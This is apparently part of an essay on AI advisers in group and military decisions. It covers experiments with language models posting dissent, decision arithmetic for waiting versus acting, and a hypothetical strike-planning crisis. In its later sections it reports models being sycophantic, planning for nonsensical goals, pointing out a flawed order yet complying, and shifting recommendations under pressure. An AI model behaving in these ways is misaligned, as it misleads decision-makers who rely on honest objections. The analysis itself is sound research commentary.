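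Structured debate gives each side its own advocate. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, cites an economic argument for this by Dewatripont and Tirole, who say that advocates report facts selectively but competition between them keeps this in check. That helps only if the advocates debate the right question. For example, two officers who debate which launcher to hit first won't establish whether hitting launchers makes sense.

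A language model has no career to risk by objecting, though its objections aren't sincere in the way a worried officer's are. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose pay seemed to depend partly on the seniors. The groups made business decisions, such as whom to promote. In one of each group's two discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 out of 7, and the participants' workload didn't increase significantly. But the tasks had no correct answers, so the higher satisfaction may not mean that the decisions were better.

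*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also tested a way to make it safer for juniors to raise their own objections. In some groups, the junior could send an objection privately to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. But juniors felt less safe with this arrangement than without any AI (3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3). Several said the others had overlooked their points, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

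As in the 2025 experiment, juniors were more satisfied in groups where the AI made only its own counterarguments. But the juniors' scores for feeling safe have the same average and spread in both papers, which suggests that the later paper includes the earlier groups. The result therefore probably isn't independent confirmation.

The best evidence that a language model can improve a group's decision comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 138 groups of three strangers did a hiring task much like Bowman's choice between two drugs. Each member knew facts that the others didn't, and the group had to combine them. After each message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It intervened only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. It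 saw the conversation but had no other information about the candidates.

Without the model, 32.6 per cent of groups chose correctly, compared with 56.5 per cent with it, whether it messaged each member privately or the whole group. The groups sent about as many messages as before and reported no extra workload. People preferred the version that messaged everyone, partly because they disliked that their colleagues got different messages in the private version.

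This experiment can't show how much the counterarguments contributed, because the model also gave summaries and encouragement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to agree on a candidate. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from helping people reach agreement, which is almost the opposite of protecting dissent. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a similar facilitator got people to share more information but didn't reliably improve their decisions.

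### What an adviser could do

These results suggest that a useful adviser would give people missing information and leave the judgement to them. It could start by checking who set the deadline and what would happen if the staff missed it. Sometimes the deadline exists because the adviser itself sped up the work. If a staff used to prepare a target list every three days and now prepares one daily because the software makes this possible, tonight's deadline may have nothing to do with the enemy. An adviser with access to old schedules could point this out.

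An AI adviser can also improve its advice by asking about unclear instructions. For *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business problems with three ambiguities each, such as an undefined goal of "broad market adoption". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better advice once experts had resolved the ambiguities, and in particular kept more closely to the constraints in the problem. Four models identified between 83 and 96 per cent of the ambiguities, but it helped that they were told to find exactly three in each problem. An adviser handling a real request won't know how many to look for, so it might miss the important question or ask too many.

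The adviser could separate reversible steps, such as a surveillance flight that a staff can recall, from irreversible ones, such as a strike. Some steps are only partly reversible, because the other side may react before the staff changes its mind. The adviser could therefore state how long each step would stay reversible, and reserve its warnings for steps that close off other choices. Much of the value of Kennedy's blockade was that it left stronger action available later.

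Someone also needs to keep track of what many small decisions add up to. Suppose each strike has a 1 per cent chance of killing civilians, independently of the others. An officer approving one strike may reasonably call the risk low, but after 300 strikes, the chance that at least one has killed civilians is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Software can easily keep such totals, along with aircraft lost, ammunition left and promises made to allies. It could report them to whoever decides on the campaign, who may never see the individual approvals.

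Before ranking options, the adviser could offer two or three descriptions of the problem and explain what evidence would distinguish them. Monick and Zhang found that the wording of a case affected whether emergency physicians listed a blood clot, so a single summary can rule out an explanation before anyone has considered it. These descriptions should probably be short but include some reasoning. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people caught an estimated 54 per cent of errors in a model's medium-length explanations, compared with 25 per cent in short ones and 31 per cent in long ones. But the experiment had only 24 participants and seven wrong explanations, so some errors may simply have been easier to spot.

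Finally, the adviser could pass people's objections upward in their own words. A summary such as "most analysts support the plan" can hide one analyst's well-founded objection. The experiment with juniors shows the danger of presenting a person's objection as the machine's. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, therefore prioritises authenticity over anonymity. Naming the analyst lets the commander ask them questions but also exposes them, so the analyst should choose whether to be named.

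### Is it worth waiting?

Suppose acting now would be right 80 per cent of the time, waiting a day would raise this to 92 per cent, and an error loses 100 units of whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as money or lives. The expected loss from error is 20 units (0.2 × 100) when acting now and 8 units (0.08 × 100) after waiting. Waiting is therefore better if the delay itself loses less than the difference of 12 units.

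The staff may also have choices between acting now and waiting a whole day. Suppose a day's delay costs 8, and that six hours would cost only 2 and achieve most of the improvement:

| Choice | Chance of being right | Expected cost of errors | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait six hours | 89% | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Wait a day | 92% | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Waiting six hours is better than waiting a day, and both are better than acting now. Waiting is worth less if the staff can reverse a mistake. If a mistake causes a loss of 20 instead of 100, waiting a day reduces the expected loss by only 2.4, and waiting six hours by only 1.8. Both reductions are smaller than the loss from the delay, so the staff should act now and correct any mistake later.

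The answer is the opposite in missile defence. Suppose a battery is tracking an object that may be an incoming missile. Waiting another ten seconds would raise the chance of identifying it correctly from 80 to 92 per cent, but would also leave less time to shoot it down, which adds 50 units of expected harm. If a misidentification does 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 58 from waiting and 20 from acting at once, so the crew should act.

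Even here, the answer depends on which mistake the crew is likely to make. If most errors would mean shooting down an airliner, and each error counts as a loss of 500, ten more seconds would reduce the expected loss from errors by 60 (0.12 × 500) and add a loss of 50 from the delay, so the crew should wait. Better still, the crew could check the airline schedules before anything appears on the radar, which would improve its judgement without using any of those seconds.

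### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows the chance that a decision to bomb another country is right. A staff might agree only that waiting would improve the odds by between 4 and 20 percentage points, and that a mistake would do between 50 and 200 units of harm. Waiting would then prevent between 2 and 40 units of expected harm. If the delay itself would do 1 unit of harm, the staff should wait whichever estimates are right, and if it would do 50, they should act. If it would do 10, they can't tell from these estimates whether to wait.

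In that case the adviser should identify the guess that decides the answer. If a delay does 10 units of harm and an error does 100, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of deciding correctly by more than 10 percentage points. The staff can then discuss what it expects to learn by tomorrow that could change its decision. If nobody can name anything, that chance will probably be about the same tomorrow. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects commanders and staffs to spend more of their time judging uncertainty in this way as AI takes over assembling information.

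An overconfident adviser would recommend acting now too often. Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm, and the chance that acting now is right is 80 per cent. An adviser that puts that chance at 95 per cent will conclude that waiting can prevent at most 5 units of expected harm, when it could prevent up to 20. It will then recommend acting now even when the delay would do only 8 units of harm. For common decisions, such as reading scans, people can check how often advice given with 80 per cent confidence turned out to be right. There have been too few wars to check advice about them this way, so a precise probability about a war is still a guess.

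The calculation also assumes that people use the extra day to learn more. If they spend it approving more targets, the chance of being right may stay at 80 per cent, and the delay will have gained them nothing. An adviser that recommends waiting should therefore also suggest what to find out in the meantime and who could do it. As in the hospital cases, a faster test is better than a longer wait if both provide the same information.

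### One request, two advisers

In a hypothetical crisis, a country has seized a foreign tanker, and the government that owns the ship has responded with five days of strikes on coastal missile launchers. At 2 p.m. on the sixth day, a staff officer asks an AI adviser for the ten best targets for that night. The minister will choose from them at 6 p.m.

One version of the adviser just answers the request quickly. Within a minute it gives an accurate list of ten launchers and radar sites, with a suitable weapon and the expected damage for each. The staff spends the afternoon checking the list, and the minister approves eight of the targets. The next morning the officer asks for ten more.

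The other version produces the same list just as quickly, but puts half a page of notes above it:

- The 6 p.m. deadline comes from the staff's own daily schedule. The one deadline known to come from outside is that a sick member of the tanker's crew will run out of medicine in four days.
- The staff can recall surveillance flights and ships. It can't undo a strike, and the third target on the list is a communications tower that the mediators are using.
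- The minister approved each round of strikes as a limited response. Together they have destroyed 46 of the 60 known launchers and most of the coastal radar, which the other side could mistake for preparations for an invasion.
- The other country may be trying to close the shipping lane, or it may want to exchange the crew for its own detained sailors. Destroying launchers helps mainly in the first case. The mediators could ask about the sailors tonight.
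- On the third day, an analyst objected that no launcher had moved since the seizure. The analyst's full note is attached.

The chief of staff reads this in three minutes, removes the tower from the list and asks the mediators about the sailors. At 6 p.m. the minister spends half an hour on what the other country wants before looking at any targets. The minister may still approve the strikes, and may be right to. If the minister waits and a launcher sinks a ship overnight, the notes will have contributed to the deaths on board.

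The second version mainly needs access to the schedule, the earlier approvals and the analyst's note, which a targeting system may not have. It doesn't need to be much more intelligent than the first, but somebody must have asked it to behave this way before the crisis. Its role is similar to that of the experienced advisers Eisenhardt found close to the chief executive at all four of her fast companies.

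### When warnings become noise

People may stop reading an AI adviser's warnings. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites research in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grew tired of constant alerts. Warnings can also cause the problem they are meant to prevent, because they take time to read. If a staff handles 200 requests a day and each comes with a warning that takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes almost seven hours.

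The adviser should therefore attach warnings to only a few requests, using triggers such as an irreversible step, a failed prediction or a total that has passed a limit. Four warnings a day would take eight minutes. The staff could record how often each trigger's warnings changed a decision and remove the triggers whose warnings never do. But some useful warnings will rarely change anything. A hundred three-minute warnings take five hours, which is easily worth it if they prevent one disastrous attack.

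### Delays that kill

Waiting can be as deadly as a mistake. A patient with a severe infection may die while doctors discuss the diagnosis, and hostages may die while a government considers its options. An AI adviser that always recommended more thought would therefore be dangerous. It has to estimate the harm from delay as carefully as the harm from error. It should also give its fast answer immediately, with its questions alongside. Where seconds matter, people should deliberate beforehand by setting rules for when to fire, and review those rules afterwards. An automatic pause also has to suit its purpose, as the five-second trading halt in Chicago did during the flash crash.

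An opponent may refuse to slow down. If this creates a real deadline, the adviser should report it and help the staff meet it. An opponent who learns that the adviser recommends waiting whenever the situation is unclear could also use decoys and contradictory reports to keep it unclear. The staff could protect itself by limiting how long it will wait and preparing a response for when the time runs out. Opponents can also create false urgency, for example with an ultimatum they don't intend to enforce. Checking where the deadline comes from would help against that.

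### Who chooses the pace?

An adviser that slows people down for their own good takes over a decision that belongs to them. In the meal experiment, people in the waiting group saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, although the delay was artificial. A short deception like this may be acceptable in a 15-minute experiment, but a commander who discovered one in a headquarters would have good reason to distrust everything else the adviser produced.

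Even an honest adviser influences the agenda when it chooses what to flag. Park cites a theory by the economists Aghion and Tirole, in which real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, whatever the formal rules. A commander who signs every order may in practice be following the software's priorities. To limit this, the commander could decide in advance what triggers a warning, and the software could let the commander dismiss any warning with one click.

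Whether the adviser should record those dismissals is harder to decide. Without a record, an officer under pressure could switch off the warnings and no superior would know. But officers may delay justified attacks if they fear that an investigator will later ask why they ignored the software. A reasonable compromise would be to report changes to the triggers immediately, and to review individual dismissals in batches without assuming that each was a mistake.

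### Shallow, flattering or one-sided dissent

The adviser may also be bad at objecting. Language models are prone to sycophancy, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models three flawed orders. Three of the models refused one order, to invent a cause for an incident so that a report would be ready in time. Two clearly objected to another, to move half of a company's customers to a new product without losing any sales of the old one, and a third pointed out the problem but complied anyway.

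The models did worst when the goal made no sense. The researchers described a product meant to relieve loneliness around the world, and defined success as 100 users in the first month. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 planned for the goal as given. Higher-level judgement needs this kind of objection most. But the researchers used only one problem of each type, and newer models have since replaced these, so the result doesn't measure how today's models behave. It is still a reason to test an adviser before relying on it.

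Tailoring an adviser to its user could make this worse. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, warns that an adviser designed around a decision-maker's preferences can become an echo chamber. A minister who dislikes objections might gradually train the adviser to stop making them. An organisation could prevent this by having someone else control the settings for objections, and by regularly giving the adviser a plan with a known flaw to check that it still objects.

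A model's training can also limit what it will recommend. Park gave models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either keep producing or stop to find the cause. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and counted how often a model that had favoured the cautious option switched to the other. Meta's Llama switched in 66.7 per cent of cases without alignment training, which teaches a model values such as safety and honesty, and in 8.8 per cent with it. Small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic switched in 25.0 and 1.7 per cent of cases respectively.

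Part of this difference comes from the models' initial preferences. The untrained Llama preferred the cautious option only slightly, so a little pressure was enough to change its answer. Park treats resistance to switching as a limit on what organisations can get from an adviser. Sometimes it is, but some resistance is useful, because an adviser that changed its recommendation whenever someone mentioned a crisis would offer no protection against false urgency.

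The greater danger is that a commander with legitimate but unusual priorities never hears the best case for them. Training can also change whose interests a model ranks first, and neither the original ranking nor the new one is neutral. When Park asked Llama to rank the people affected by business decisions, the untrained version put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and the trained version 28 per cent, mostly because the trained version favoured customers instead.

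A staff could ask for the best case for each option before asking for a recommendation. It could also put the same question to models from different companies. In Park's dilemmas about the welfare of outsiders, OpenAI's model switched under pressure in 78 per cent of cases and Anthropic's in 11 per cent. A staff that consulted both would often get conflicting advice and have to work out for itself which considerations mattered more.
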